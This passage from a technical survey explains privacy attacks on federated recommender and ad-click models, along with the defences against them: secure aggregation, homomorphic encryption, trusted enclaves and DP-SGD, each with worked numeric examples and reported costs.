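*RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) attacks the same type of neural network with a more systematic search. The server looks for the combination of interactions and private numbers that would best reproduce the whole update. The table compares the two attacks by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that were real with the share of real items that the attack flagged. A perfect attack scores 1.

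| Data | Random guessing | Yuan and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Games (Steam) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Mobile phone products (Amazon) | 0.20 | 0.65 | Not tested |

For films, the newer attack recovered almost the entire history. Its AUC, here the chance that it ranks a real item above a decoy, was 0.998 for films and 0.960 for games. The results for games are only loosely comparable, because the two groups used different versions of the Steam data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports over 90% accuracy for the 2023 attack. That figure comes from a preliminary test in which the attacker knew all of the person's other labels, while the F1 scores in the table are for the real attack.

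Yuan and colleagues divided the MovieLens users into 20 groups by number of interactions and found that the attack worked better on users with fewer interactions. This matters for advertising, where most people click on very few ads.

The attack of Yuan and colleagues did less well, with F1 between 0.39 and 0.60, against a second type of model in which the private numbers hold more of what is learned and the shared rows hold less. This suggested a defence that penalises training on the phone for moving the shared rows far from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.21 for films, while the share of people whose hidden film appeared in the top ten fell only from 36.9% to 35.3%. For games the attack also dropped to chance, but the share of people whose hidden game appeared in the top ten fell from 66.5% to 59.6%.

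Pham and colleagues report that their attack still beats the older one under this defence, with an F1 score of 0.38 against 0.32. Both scores are weak, because flagging every item would score 0.33 when there are four decoys for each real one. The defence therefore removed most of what either attack could recover, but it has no mathematical guarantee, and a better attack may get around it.

An update can also reveal facts about a person that are not in the list of items. Zhang, Yuan and Yin (2022), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, assumed that the server knows the age and gender of 10% of users, who might have shared them voluntarily or for money. The server trained a classifier on those users' updates and applied it to everyone else's. On two MovieLens datasets, the classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.68 for gender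 and 0.52 to 0.53 for age, which was split into three groups.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Zhang and colleagues compare them with random guessing, which is easy to beat because MovieLens has far more men than women. Their recommender also used age and gender as inputs, and the part of the model that processes them leaked the most. Other parts also leaked, so removing those inputs would probably not stop the leak.

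All of these results come from simulations on public datasets of films, games and products. Pham and colleagues say in their conference presentation that federated recommenders have been researched but not deployed in the real world. None of the attacks targeted a live ad model, though a click model with a row for each ad has the same weakness.

### Do the attacks need small batches?

A common objection is that attacks succeed only under unrealistic conditions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument that federated learning poses no substantial privacy risk in practice, because reconstructing users' data requires small batches and knowledge of how that data is distributed. Du, Hu and Wang (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic study of these attacks, also found that researchers had demonstrated them mainly in ideal settings.

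The objection is reasonable for models without a separate row for each item. Pham and colleagues tested it on a search model that ranks documents by shared features and learns from clicks. Their model resembles an ad model that relies on descriptions of ads rather than their identities. They first tried ordinary gradient inversion, in which a server that follows the protocol searches for the data that would produce the closest match to an update.

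| Data | Searches per update | AUC for recovering clicks |
|---|---|---|
| MQ2007 (smaller dataset) | 4 | 0.75–0.95 |
| MQ2007 (smaller dataset) | 16 | 0.53–0.71 |
| MSLR-WEB10K (larger dataset) | 12 to 48 | 0.50–0.55 |

With more searches in each update, their effects blended together and recovery fell towards 0.5, the level of guessing. Long local training also makes recovery harder. Song, Wang and Zuazua (2023) note in *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* that attacks often fail under federated averaging because the server receives only the result of many training steps. They partly overcame this for images by estimating the intermediate steps.

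But the protection from blending may not last. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* (2022) proposes working out the model that would best fit one person's data, and then attacking that model. According to the study, large batches, many passes over the data and large datasets do not weaken this approach. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that comes with a way to verify its results. Attackers usually cannot tell a correct reconstruction from a wrong one, and a row of numbers is much harder to judge than a recovered photograph, which has made tabular data seem safer. Advertising records are mostly tabular, so this attack removes one reason to consider them safe.

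The objection fails for embedding rows because a larger batch changes more rows, which makes the list of items longer without hiding it. The server can also still separate real items from decoys. The MovieLens users in Pham and colleagues' experiment had used 106 films on average, so a typical update covered about 530 films including decoys. Each phone went through its data 20 times before sending anything, and the attack still reached an AUC of 0.998.

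### What survives when many updates are combined

Combining updates from different people protects them better than large batches do. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many updates but no single one. It would prevent the server from running the recommender attacks described above in their original form, because they start from one person's update. But the sum can still reveal a good deal.

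Suppose a second phone, phone B, joins the six-ad example. Its owner has private numbers of 0.2 and 0.6, and clicked the pushchair ad but ignored the car insurance ad.

| Ad | Change from phone A | Change from phone B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | −0.2, +0.1 | 0, 0 | −0.2, +0.1 |
| Running shoes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Debt advice | +0.2, −0.1 | 0, 0 | +0.2, −0.1 |
| Pushchair | 0, 0 | +0.1, +0.3 | +0.1, +0.3 |
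| Hearing aid | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Car insurance | −0.2, +0.1 | −0.1, −0.3 | −0.3, −0.2 |

Only the car insurance row combines updates from both people. The sums for tents and debt advice are exactly what phone A sent. They also have the same proportions apart from the sign, which suggests that they come from the same person. The sum doesn't include a name, but the server may have a record of which ads it sent to whom. If phone A was the only participating phone to receive the debt advice ad, the server can link the click to that phone's owner.

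Such rows are common in large catalogues. Niu and colleagues found that, with 100 Taobao users in a round, there was an 86.7% probability that the total for a given row came from a single user. They contrast this with Google's phone keyboard, whose vocabulary of 10,000 words overlaps much more between users. Summing therefore protects someone who clicks a popular ad better than someone who clicks a rare one, and ads for rare illnesses or unusual debts are more sensitive. More participants per round would help, but with tens of millions of ads, many rows would still have only one contributor.

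Hiding which rows each update changes does not fully solve this. *SecEmb* (2025) splits every update between two servers in encoded form, but the servers then reconstruct the total in readable form, including any row that only one person changed.

A server that breaks the protocol can recover much more. Pham and colleagues simulated one that sends participants altered item descriptions, chosen so that every update except the target's is zero and the sum equals the target's update. On the smaller search dataset, with four searches per person, the server recovered the target's clicks with an AUC of 1.00, whether 10 or 1,000 people took part. When participants added noise to their updates, the AUC with 1,000 people fell to between 0.51 and 0.54.

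Altering the descriptions also defeated the blending that had protected users in the larger search dataset, raising AUC from about 0.5 to between 0.80 and 1.00. The server had to control all of the item features to do this. With 48 searches per update, a server that controlled only half of the features did no better than chance. Users could try to detect the manipulation by comparing what they receive, but a personalised service sends different items to different people anyway, and the comparison could reveal what each person was shown.

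## What does it cost to hide the updates?

A server that trains by federated averaging needs only the sum of the phones' updates, so designers can hide the individual updates without changing the training method. The phones can add masks that cancel in the sum, encrypt their updates so that the server can add them without reading them, or send them to sealed hardware that does the adding. Hiding the updates barely reduces accuracy, but it adds network traffic and computing time, and it requires users and companies to trust someone other than the server.

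### Masks that cancel in the sum

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a secure aggregation method designed at Google for phones. In a small example, three phones, A, B and C, each hold one private number. Their arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 is followed by 0. A and B agree on a random mask of 71, A and C on 38, and B and C on 64. In each pair, the first phone adds the mask to its number and the second subtracts it.

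| Phone | Private number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +71, +38 | 21 |
| B | 5 | −71, +64 | 98 |
| C | 30 | −38, −64 | 28 |

The three numbers sent add up to 147, which is 47 on this clock. That matches the sum of the private numbers, 12 + 5 + 30, because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing from a single message, because with random masks phone A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whatever its private number.

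A real update is a long list of decimals. The phone clips and scales them, rounds them to whole numbers, and then masks each one. The rounding is the only loss of accuracy. Federated averaging uses a weighted average, so each phone multiplies its update by its number of examples and masks both the result and the number of examples. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

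### When a phone drops out

Phones often lose their connection. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) puts the usual dropout rate at 6% to 10%. If phone C drops out before sending its number, the server gets 21 + 98, which is 19 on the clock. The true sum of A and B is 17, but the server's total still includes the masks they shared with C.

The phones prepare for this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing. Suppose C's secret is 7. C picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. Phone A gets the value at x = 1, which is 10, and phone B gets the value at x = 2, which is 13. Together, A and B can work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. Neither can do this alone, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. In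 the protocol, the secret is the key that generates C's masks. The server collects the pieces, rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 38 and 64, subtracts them and gets 17.

This repair creates a new privacy risk. If C was only slow and its 28 arrives a moment later, the server already knows both of C's masks. It can add them back to get 28 + 38 + 64 = 130, or 30, which is C's private number. A dishonest server could also pretend that C's message was late.

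Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone add a second mask of its own, which it also shares in pieces among the other phones. If C's own mask is 55, it sends 83 instead of 28. The server may ask the other phones for the pieces of a phone's pairwise masks or the pieces of its own mask, but honest phones never hand over both. If the server declares C lost and the 83 then arrives, removing the pairwise masks leaves 85, which is C's update with the mask of 55 still added.

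The number of phones that must stay to the end depends on how much users distrust the server. More than half is enough if the server follows the protocol. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server might misreport which phones dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some phones.

The version in Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, runs as follows.

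1. Each phone creates keys and sends the public halves to the server, which passes them on. Every pair of phones can now calculate the same secret seed without ever sending it.
2. Each phone splits its secret key and the seed of its own mask into pieces, encrypts one piece for every other phone and sends them through the server.
3. Each phone stretches its seeds into masks as long as the model, adds them to its update and sends the result.
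4. The server announces which phones are still there. In the stronger variant, the phones sign this list, so that the server cannot show different lists to different phones.
5. The remaining phones send the pieces the server needs to remove the leftover masks.

The server carries all the messages, so in the first step it could hand out its own keys and impersonate the other phones. The 2017 version guards against this with a public register of keys, which someone other than the server has to run honestly.

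### How the traffic grows

With n phones, k numbers in the model and R possible values for each number, a phone sends

(256(7n − 4) + k⌈log₂(n(R − 1) + 1)⌉ + n) / (k⌈log₂ R⌉)

times as much as it would without protection. The first term covers keys and secret pieces, and grows with the number of phones. The second is the masked update. It is larger than the plain one because each masked number must have room for the whole sum: adding up 1,024 numbers of 16 bits can take 26 bits. The first two rows of the table are cases that Bonawitz and colleagues report, and the third applies their formula to the small AdFL model with 10,000 phones in a round.

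| Phones | Numbers in the model | Keys and pieces | Masked update | Compared with plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 0.2 MB | 3.4 MB | 1.73 times |
| 16,384 | 16.8 million | 3.7 MB | 62.9 MB | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 | 330,000 | 2.2 MB | 1.2 MB | 5.3 times |

Large models therefore meet the designers' goal of at most doubling the plain traffic, but a small model with many phones misses it by a wide margin. In *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues later made the overhead per phone grow much more slowly with the number of phones. According to the comparison in *LightSecAgg* (2021), the part for keys and pieces grows with the logarithm of that number, so going from a thousand phones to a million doubles it instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

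The server's work is the other bottleneck. For every phone that drops out, the server must recompute the masks that phone shared with each surviving phone, and each mask is as long as the model. If 100 out of 1,000 phones drop out, the server must recompute 90,000 masks. *LightSecAgg* has the server rebuild the sum of the surviving phones' masks in one step, no matter which phones dropped out. This requires the phones to send each other encoded pieces of their masks beforehand, and these pieces grow with the model.

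Other protocols also move the work more than they remove it. According to *DisAgg* (2026), Flamingo reuses one setup over many rounds and relies on a small committee of phones to help remove the masks. Willow, which Google adopted as the successor to its original protocol, needs a fixed committee for two rounds of setup and two of decryption. In TACITA, the server sums encrypted updates without waiting for everyone, but the messages are larger and the proofs take a lot of computation to produce.

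### Why a large embedding table is the hard case

A phone that masks its update has to send every row of the embedding table, instead of only the few rows the update changes, because the choice of rows would reveal the items. The 1.6 billion numbers for Alibaba's ad identities would take 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Masking across 1,024 phones would increase each phone's upload to 5.2 gigabytes per round.

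*SecEmb* avoids this with two servers. Suppose a phone has changed the third of four rows by 6, so its update is (0, 0, 6, 0). It could send (4, 9, 1, 7) to one server and (−4, −9, 5, −7) to the other. Each list looks random, and the two add up to the update. Each server adds up the lists it receives from all phones before the two servers combine their totals.

These lists would still be as long as the table, so the protocol compresses each into a short key. A server can use the key to compute the entry for any row without learning which row is special. The length of a key grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The phone downloads the rows it needs with the same kind of key, so it no longer has to reveal which products they are for. It also pads the rows to a fixed number to hide how many items its owner used.

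The table shows how much each person uploads per round for matrix factorisation, compared with a two-server protocol that splits the whole parameter table. That protocol already requires the least upload of the conventional ones.

| Items | Whole table | *SecEmb* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,682 | 0.86 MB | 0.17 MB |
| 10,681 | 5.47 MB | 0.28 MB |
| 93,386 | 47.81 MB | 0.52 MB |

On an Amazon dataset with 9.3 million items, the upload shrank by a factor of about 2,500. Accuracy stayed the same, while methods that compress the updates to save traffic lost 1.3% to 2% in accuracy on average.

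The upload shrinks only for the embedding table. In a larger neural network with 1,682 items, most of the upload came from the other layers, so the total fell only from 14.95 to 14.22 MB. The servers also have more work, because they must evaluate each key for every item in the catalogue. With 50 million ads and 100 rows per person, each server performs 5 billion evaluations per person per round. The scheme fails completely if the two servers share what they receive. An advertising company would therefore need a second organisation to run one of them, and users would have to trust the two not to collude.

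*Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* needs only one server. Each pair of phones uses a shared seed to choose which positions in the update to send, so the choice reveals nothing about the data. This suits a model whose numbers all change in every round. In an embedding table, though, a person's data changes only a few rows, and the phone would often leave those out.

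### Adding numbers under encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the phones don't need to exchange anything with each other. Each phone encrypts its update, the server adds the encrypted updates, and whoever holds the key decrypts only the total. The Paillier scheme, a classic choice, is additive: it can add encrypted numbers but not multiply them together. It works with remainders after division, and an example with tiny primes shows every step.

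1. The key holder picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, 35. All calculations below keep only the remainder after division by 35², which is 1,225.
2. To encrypt a number m, a phone picks a random r and computes (1 + 35m) × r³⁵. Phone A encrypts 12 with r = 2 and gets 228. Phone B encrypts 5 with r = 3 and gets 257.
3. The server multiplies the two encrypted numbers. 228 × 257 is 58,596, which leaves a remainder of 1,021.
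4. The key holder raises 1,021 to the power of 12, a number that follows from the secret primes, and gets 1,016. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 29. Multiplying by 3, which also follows from the primes, gives 87, and the remainder after division by 35 is 17.

The result is 12 + 5, though the server received neither number unencrypted. Multiplying the encrypted numbers adds the originals because (1 + 35a)(1 + 35b) equals 1 + 35(a + b) + 1,225ab, and the last term leaves no remainder when divided by 1,225. The random factor makes two encryptions of the same number look different, so the server cannot recognise an encrypted zero.

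Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, so real keys use a product with thousands of bits, which makes the encrypted messages large. With a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes up 4,096 bits, 128 times the size of a 32-bit number. To hide which films a person rated, Chai and colleagues' scheme sends an encrypted row for every film. For 10,000 films and 32 numbers per film, that would be 164 MB per upload instead of 1.3 MB, although a phone can pack several small numbers into one encrypted number. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected Paillier-based sums because they require a lot of computation, and *SecEmb* describes the overhead of Chai and colleagues' encrypted matrix factorisation as substantial.

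CKKS, a newer scheme, is better suited to neural networks. It encrypts a list of decimals at once, and can add or multiply such lists position by position. Its security relies on small random errors that stay in the result, so a sum of 0.17 might decrypt to 0.1700001. CKKS is therefore called approximate, but an error this small is harmless in a model's weights.

Nguyen, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy-Centric Approach*, measured how CKKS affects federated training. Three simulated clients trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, each with three of the ten digits missing from its data. The researchers also tested a hybrid in which the client encrypts its update with Rubato. This cipher is designed for use with homomorphic encryption and produces much shorter messages than CKKS. The server then converts the upload to CKKS using an encrypted copy of the client's key.

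| Per client and round | No encryption | CKKS | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.92% | 65.92% | 65.92% |
| Client's time | 2.73 s | 3.01 s | 2.81 s |
| Server's time | 0.00005 s | 0.004 s | 6.75 s |
| Upload | 0.56 MB | 16.8 MB | 1.05 MB |
| Download | 0.56 MB | 16.8 MB | 16.8 MB |

Encrypting the updates with CKKS left accuracy unchanged to the last reported digit, on the full test set and on three parts of it. The server's work took 80 times as long, but at 0.004 seconds it was still negligible. The main burden is traffic, which rose to 30 times the unencrypted amount. That figure understates the overhead, because the researchers stored the unencrypted model as text. In a compact format, its 25,408 weights would take up about 0.1 MB, and the encrypted version is 165 times that size.

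Part of the excess comes from how CKKS packs numbers. An encrypted list has a fixed size however few numbers it holds, so the second layer, with 320 weights, took up the same 8.4 MB as the first, with 25,088. A large model would fill more of each list. But even at the first layer's rate, sending Alibaba's ad identities would take more than 500 gigabytes in each direction.

The hybrid cuts the upload to a sixteenth and moves work to the server, which also needs 33 seconds of preparation per client. With 6,500 phones in a round, the number Google uses for its keyboard, the work adds up to about 72 hours on the laptop used in the experiment. A data centre could divide it among many machines but would still have to pay for all the computing. One of the server's keys is 11 gigabytes, though the server has to receive it only once.

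Someone also has to create and keep the keys. In the experiment, a trusted dealer gave all clients the same private key. If the server obtained that key from a single client, it could decrypt everyone's updates, and a company could easily arrange this by enrolling a phone of its own. Splitting the key among several holders, as Willow's committee does, removes this weakness but requires more rounds of communication.

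### Where encryption does lower accuracy

Encrypting the sum doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because the phones do everything else on readable data. Accuracy falls when the server has to train on encrypted records or score ads under encryption, as in encrypted ad selection. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server must approximate functions such as the logistic function with polynomials.

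A simple replacement is 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48. At z = 1, it gives 72.9%, where the true value is 73.1%. At z = −4.4, it gives 117%, where the true value is a click probability of 1.2%. Designers can fit a polynomial over a wider range, but it needs more terms, and each multiplication under encryption takes time. This is a problem for click prediction because the simplest polynomials are accurate near 50%, and nearly all click probabilities are far from that.

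Designers also leave out parts of a model to keep the encrypted version simple. Šterns (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy of Course Recommendation Systems*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, studied such a case. Good matrix factorisation models contain bias terms, which record that some people give high ratings to everything and that some items get low ratings from everyone. The prediction is then

μ + b_u + b_j + u·v_j,

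where μ is the average of all ratings, b_u the person's bias and b_j the item's. Existing encrypted protocols compute only u·v_j.

Šterns put the missing terms back without new encrypted operations. Subtracting the average from all ratings beforehand accounts for μ, and the biases become extra entries in the lists of numbers. For example, a person with the list (0.5) and a bias of +0.4 gets the extended list (0.5, 0.4, 1), and a film with the list (0.6) and a bias of −0.3 gets (0.6, 1, −0.3). Multiplying these lists position by position and adding the products gives 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.4, the taste term plus both biases. Adding back an average rating of 3.5 gives a predicted rating of 3.9.

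On 100,000 film ratings, adding the missing terms cut the typical error (RMSE) from 0.9507 to 0.9213 stars. The improved model matched the old one's best result after 15 passes of training instead of 145. Šterns ran these tests without encryption, so the 3% difference in error comes from the terms left out of the model that was encrypted, not from encryption itself. The saving in encrypted computing time is an inference, but a plausible one, because the server would have fewer passes to run under encryption.

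### Sealed hardware and Google's On-Device Personalization

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, decrypts the updates inside a sealed part of a processor and adds them there as ordinary numbers. Google built this into On-Device Personalization, a now-retired Android system meant to let companies personalise products, including ads, without seeing data about individual users. Google's *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server* describes how training works.

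1. The phone downloads a public encryption key from a key service.
2. It checks in with the training server and receives a task.
3. It downloads a training plan and the current version of the model.
4. It trains the model on its own data.
5. It encrypts its update with the public key, uploads it and reports that it has finished.
6. When enough phones have done so, a program called the aggregator loads the encrypted updates into an enclave. It proves to outside coordinators that it is the published program, running unaltered. Only then does the key service release the decryption key, which can be split among several organisations so that none of them holds all of it.
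7. The aggregator limits the size of each contribution, adds the contributions up, adds noise and releases only the noisy total.
8. A second program applies the total to the model, which becomes the next version.

This design treats the company that wants the model as a possible attacker and lets it see only the output after noise has been added. Users have to trust their own phone, the enclave and the aggregator's code, which Google wrote and planned to publish so that outsiders could check it. Google acknowledged that existing enclaves may let a project's administrators look inside, and proposed extra controls to prevent this.

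Google's *On-Device Personalization* explains that only the final output needs noise, added once, because the computation runs in a sealed enclave where nobody can see the intermediate steps. The enclave thus serves as the trusted party that central noise requires.

Two features of the design reduce what needs protection. The list of numbers that describes a person can stay on the phone permanently, so it needs no noise. Each phone also receives only the part of the model it needs, which would make large embedding tables manageable. But this requires a distributor that sends each phone its rows without revealing which ones. Google names candidates such as private information retrieval, a protocol for fetching an entry from a server's database without revealing to the server which entry was fetched. The distributor, not the enclave, therefore has to solve the problem of the phone having to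 name its products.

On the phone, the company's code runs in an isolated process without access to the network or the disk. A second process, part of the system, gives it data and checks its output. The company can therefore keep its code secret, and the phone can still prevent that code from sending the owner's data to the company.

### Training on encrypted records instead of updates

Google's newer system for its Android keyboard goes further and moves training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to Google's servers, where enclaves do the training.

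Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains the key service's software and an access policy. The key service itself runs in enclaves, and the policy includes the full text of the training program. The phone ties its data to that policy. The key service then gives the decryption key only to an enclave that runs exactly this program, and it withholds the key after a set time, for instance 30 days. Outsiders can read the program in the log and check that it adds the promised noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes an earlier Google system of this kind, which produces statistics on how people use generative AI.

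This departs from federated learning in the usual sense, where the raw data stays on the device. Google has adopted a broader definition based on whether people keep control of their data and of the programs that may use it. An attacker who broke into an enclave would now find the text that people had typed, rather than the updates stored there in the older design.

In return, the new system performs better on almost every measure. For a Japanese language model, the old system trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Most of the others never got a task, and 6.5 million got one but could not finish it. The new system collected uploads from 17.8 million phones in six days and used them all equally, which reduces the bias towards phones that are often idle and charging.

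Having all the data at hand lets the system plan when to use each phone's examples. In 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, it used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the old system, a phone could take part up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. Spacing out the uses reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee, and the old system would have needed 85% more noise for the same one.

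Google then tested the English model on live keyboards, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy budget fell to a third of its previous level, from 0.641 to 0.215 on the zCDP scale that Daly and colleagues use. Under the standard conversion, with δ at one in ten billion, epsilon falls from about 8.3 to 4.7, so the gain looks smaller on this more familiar scale but is still considerable.

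The system suits advertising mainly because the phone never has to download or return an embedding table. It uploads its own records once, and their size does not depend on how many ads there are. But Google has so far used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, trained on as few as 14 machines. Alibaba's ad identities alone need 160 times as many parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the enclaves and faster connections between them. An embedding table could also reintroduce an old leak. Enclaves hide the contents of memory better than they hide which parts of it a program uses, and the rows used in an embedding table correspond to the items a person saw.

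### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server can read data from its enclaves. They placed a device between the processor and the memory modules to observe the encrypted data passing through. Two teams first did this on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University then extended the method to current DDR5 servers in a third attack, which Intel confirms in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025). They looked for data that takes few values and worked out which encrypted pattern stands for which value.

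AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack exposes data in use. AMD plans no fix because it did not design its enclaves to withstand physical attacks, and Intel takes the same position. The affected AMD technology is one of the two that Google's keyboard training runs on.

The need to open up a server rules out most attackers, including nearly all criminals who work over the internet, but not the people who maintain the machines. Researchers who demonstrated one of the DDR4 attacks named rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers, according to SecurityWeek, and said memory modules could also be tampered with during manufacture or shipping. An enclave is supposed to protect users from the company that operates the server, but that company can always reach its own hardware.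 Enclaves therefore give good protection against outsiders, curious employees without access to the machines and later changes of policy. They give much less protection than secure aggregation against an operator determined to read the data, because secure aggregation does not expose all the updates in any one place.

### The sum is still readable

None of the three methods limits what someone can learn from the combined model. If only one person changed a row, that change appears unaltered in the total, whether masks, encryption or an enclave protected it on the way. Comparing totals can also expose a person's data. In the example with three phones, the sum was 47 with phone C and 17 without it, so anyone who sees both totals can work out that C's number is 30 without breaking a mask. On-Device Personalization and the keyboard system limit such leaks by adding noise before release, and noise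 can also be combined with secure aggregation and encryption.

The figures in the table come from different experiments, so they indicate orders of magnitude.

| Method | Whom one must trust | Accuracy | Computing | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Enough of the other phones, and whoever vouches for their keys | Same except for rounding | Light on phones; the server's work grows with users, dropouts and model size | 1.7 to 2 times plain for large models, but for the whole embedding table |
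| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever holds the decryption key | Same for sums; lower if designers approximate functions or drop terms | About 10% more for the client and 80 times more for the server with CKKS | 30 times plain with CKKS, about 16 times with the hybrid |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker, the published program and everyone with physical access to the server | Same before noise | Close to ordinary computing; up to 10 million parameters so far | Close to plain, and independent of the number of ads if phones upload records |

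## How much accuracy does added noise cost?

Noise limits what anyone can learn from the combined update or the finished model, but it nearly always reduces accuracy. For ad models, the measured loss ranges from less than half a point of AUC to a complete failure to learn. It depends on the privacy budget, how much computing the company uses for training, and where the designers add the noise.

### DP-SGD step by step

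In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of examples. For each example, it calculates how every number in the model should change to improve the prediction. This list of changes is the example's gradient. The program then averages the gradients and applies the result to the model. DP-SGD changes this procedure as follows.

1. The program draws a random batch of B examples and computes each gradient separately.
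2. It measures the length of each gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, it shrinks the whole gradient to length C. This is clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random noise to every number in the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C.
5. It divides the result by B and changes the model accordingly.

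Clipping limits how much any one example can change the sum to at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide whether that example was included. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, computes epsilon from σ, the batch size and the number of steps.

Suppose a model has two numbers, with a limit of C = 1 and σ = 1. One example has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Another has the gradient (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. After clipping, the two gradients add up to (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (0.7, −1.1), the result is (1.6, −0.7), which moves the model's second number in the wrong direction. With 10,000 examples of each type, the sum would be (9,000, 4,000), and the same noise would make almost no difference.

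### Why ad data is a hard case

Clipping distorts training when clicks are rare. The simplest click model gives every display the same click probability p. During training, each display pushes p by y − p, where y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If one display in 100 gets a click, the pushes balance at p = 1%, where one push of +0.99 offsets 99 pushes of −0.01. Clipping with a limit of C = 0.1 reduces the click's push to +0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. The pushes then balance at about p = 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. A higher limit avoids this but requires more noise.

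The embedding table causes a different problem, because each example changes only the few rows it uses, but DP-SGD adds noise to every row at every step. With 32 numbers per row, C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise added to a row at each step has a typical length of 5.7, while one display can contribute a change of length at most 1, and only in the steps that include it. The row for an ad that few people have seen therefore receives mostly noise.

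The program can't skip the unused rows, because the choice of rows would reveal which items were in the batch. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) describes a method called EANA that adds noise only where the gradient is not zero. Its privacy guarantee holds only if the attacker sees nothing but the finished model.

Adding noise to every row also slows training. With 1.6 billion numbers behind Alibaba's ad identities, the program would have to draw a random number for each one at every step and update the whole table. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (*Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models*, 2023) developed two versions of DP-SGD that leave most of the table untouched. These made the gradients up to a million times smaller, with comparable accuracy.

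### Google's first measurements

In 2022, Denison and colleagues published what they believe to be the first systematic study of private training for large ad models. The study was part of an advertising workshop in 2023. They used a neural network with 78 million parameters to predict clicks in a public Criteo dataset of about 40 million displays. On a confidential Google dataset, they predicted whether a click would lead to a conversion, such as a purchase, and how many conversions would follow.

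| Epsilon | Clicks: AUC loss | Clicks: AUC | Conversion or not: AUC loss | Number of conversions: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.1943 | 0.806 | Confidential | Confidential |
| 0.5 | +16.1% | 0.774 | +10.0% | +97.0% |
| 1 | +13.6% | 0.779 | +9.5% | +85.7% |
| 3 | +8.8% | 0.789 | +8.6% | +68.2% |
| 10 | +6.3% | 0.794 | +7.3% | +60.6% |
| 50 | +5.6% | 0.795 | +5.8% | +41.2% |

For click prediction, AUC fell by 3.1 points at an epsilon of 0.5, by 2.6 points at 1 and by 1.2 points at 10. Denison and colleagues call the drop at 0.5 small, and it is for a guarantee this strong. Many people had assumed that DP-SGD would not work on ad data at all. But an advertising company would probably consider even the loss at epsilon 10 serious, because in the live system mentioned earlier, a gain of 0.2 points accompanied about 3% more clicks.

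At an epsilon of 50, which gives practically no privacy guarantee, AUC loss was still 5.6% higher than without protection. Most of that increase probably comes from clipping and the changed training settings, because little noise is added at this epsilon. Better training methods might recover some of the lost accuracy without weakening the guarantee.

The figures for the number of conversions are not directly comparable with the others, though they look much worse. They use the Poisson log loss, which depends on the size of the predictions as well as their order. The study's version also omits a non-negative constant, and including it would make the percentages smaller. Still, the loss nearly doubled at an epsilon of 0.5, so noise does appear to make counts much harder to predict.

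Neither AUC column shows whether the predictions were calibrated, so Sebbar and colleagues consider AUC less relevant for bidding models. Clipping could make every prediction too low, as in the one-number example above.

### Larger batches and more computing

Denison and colleagues achieved much of their accuracy by adapting the training to the noise. Reusing the settings that worked best without privacy protection gave clearly worse results. Increasing the batch size gave the biggest improvement.

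The program adds noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. But a larger batch also means each example is used in a larger share of the steps, so the accounting requires a higher σ, which partly offsets the gain. With a fixed number of steps, the benefit levels off as the batch size grows.

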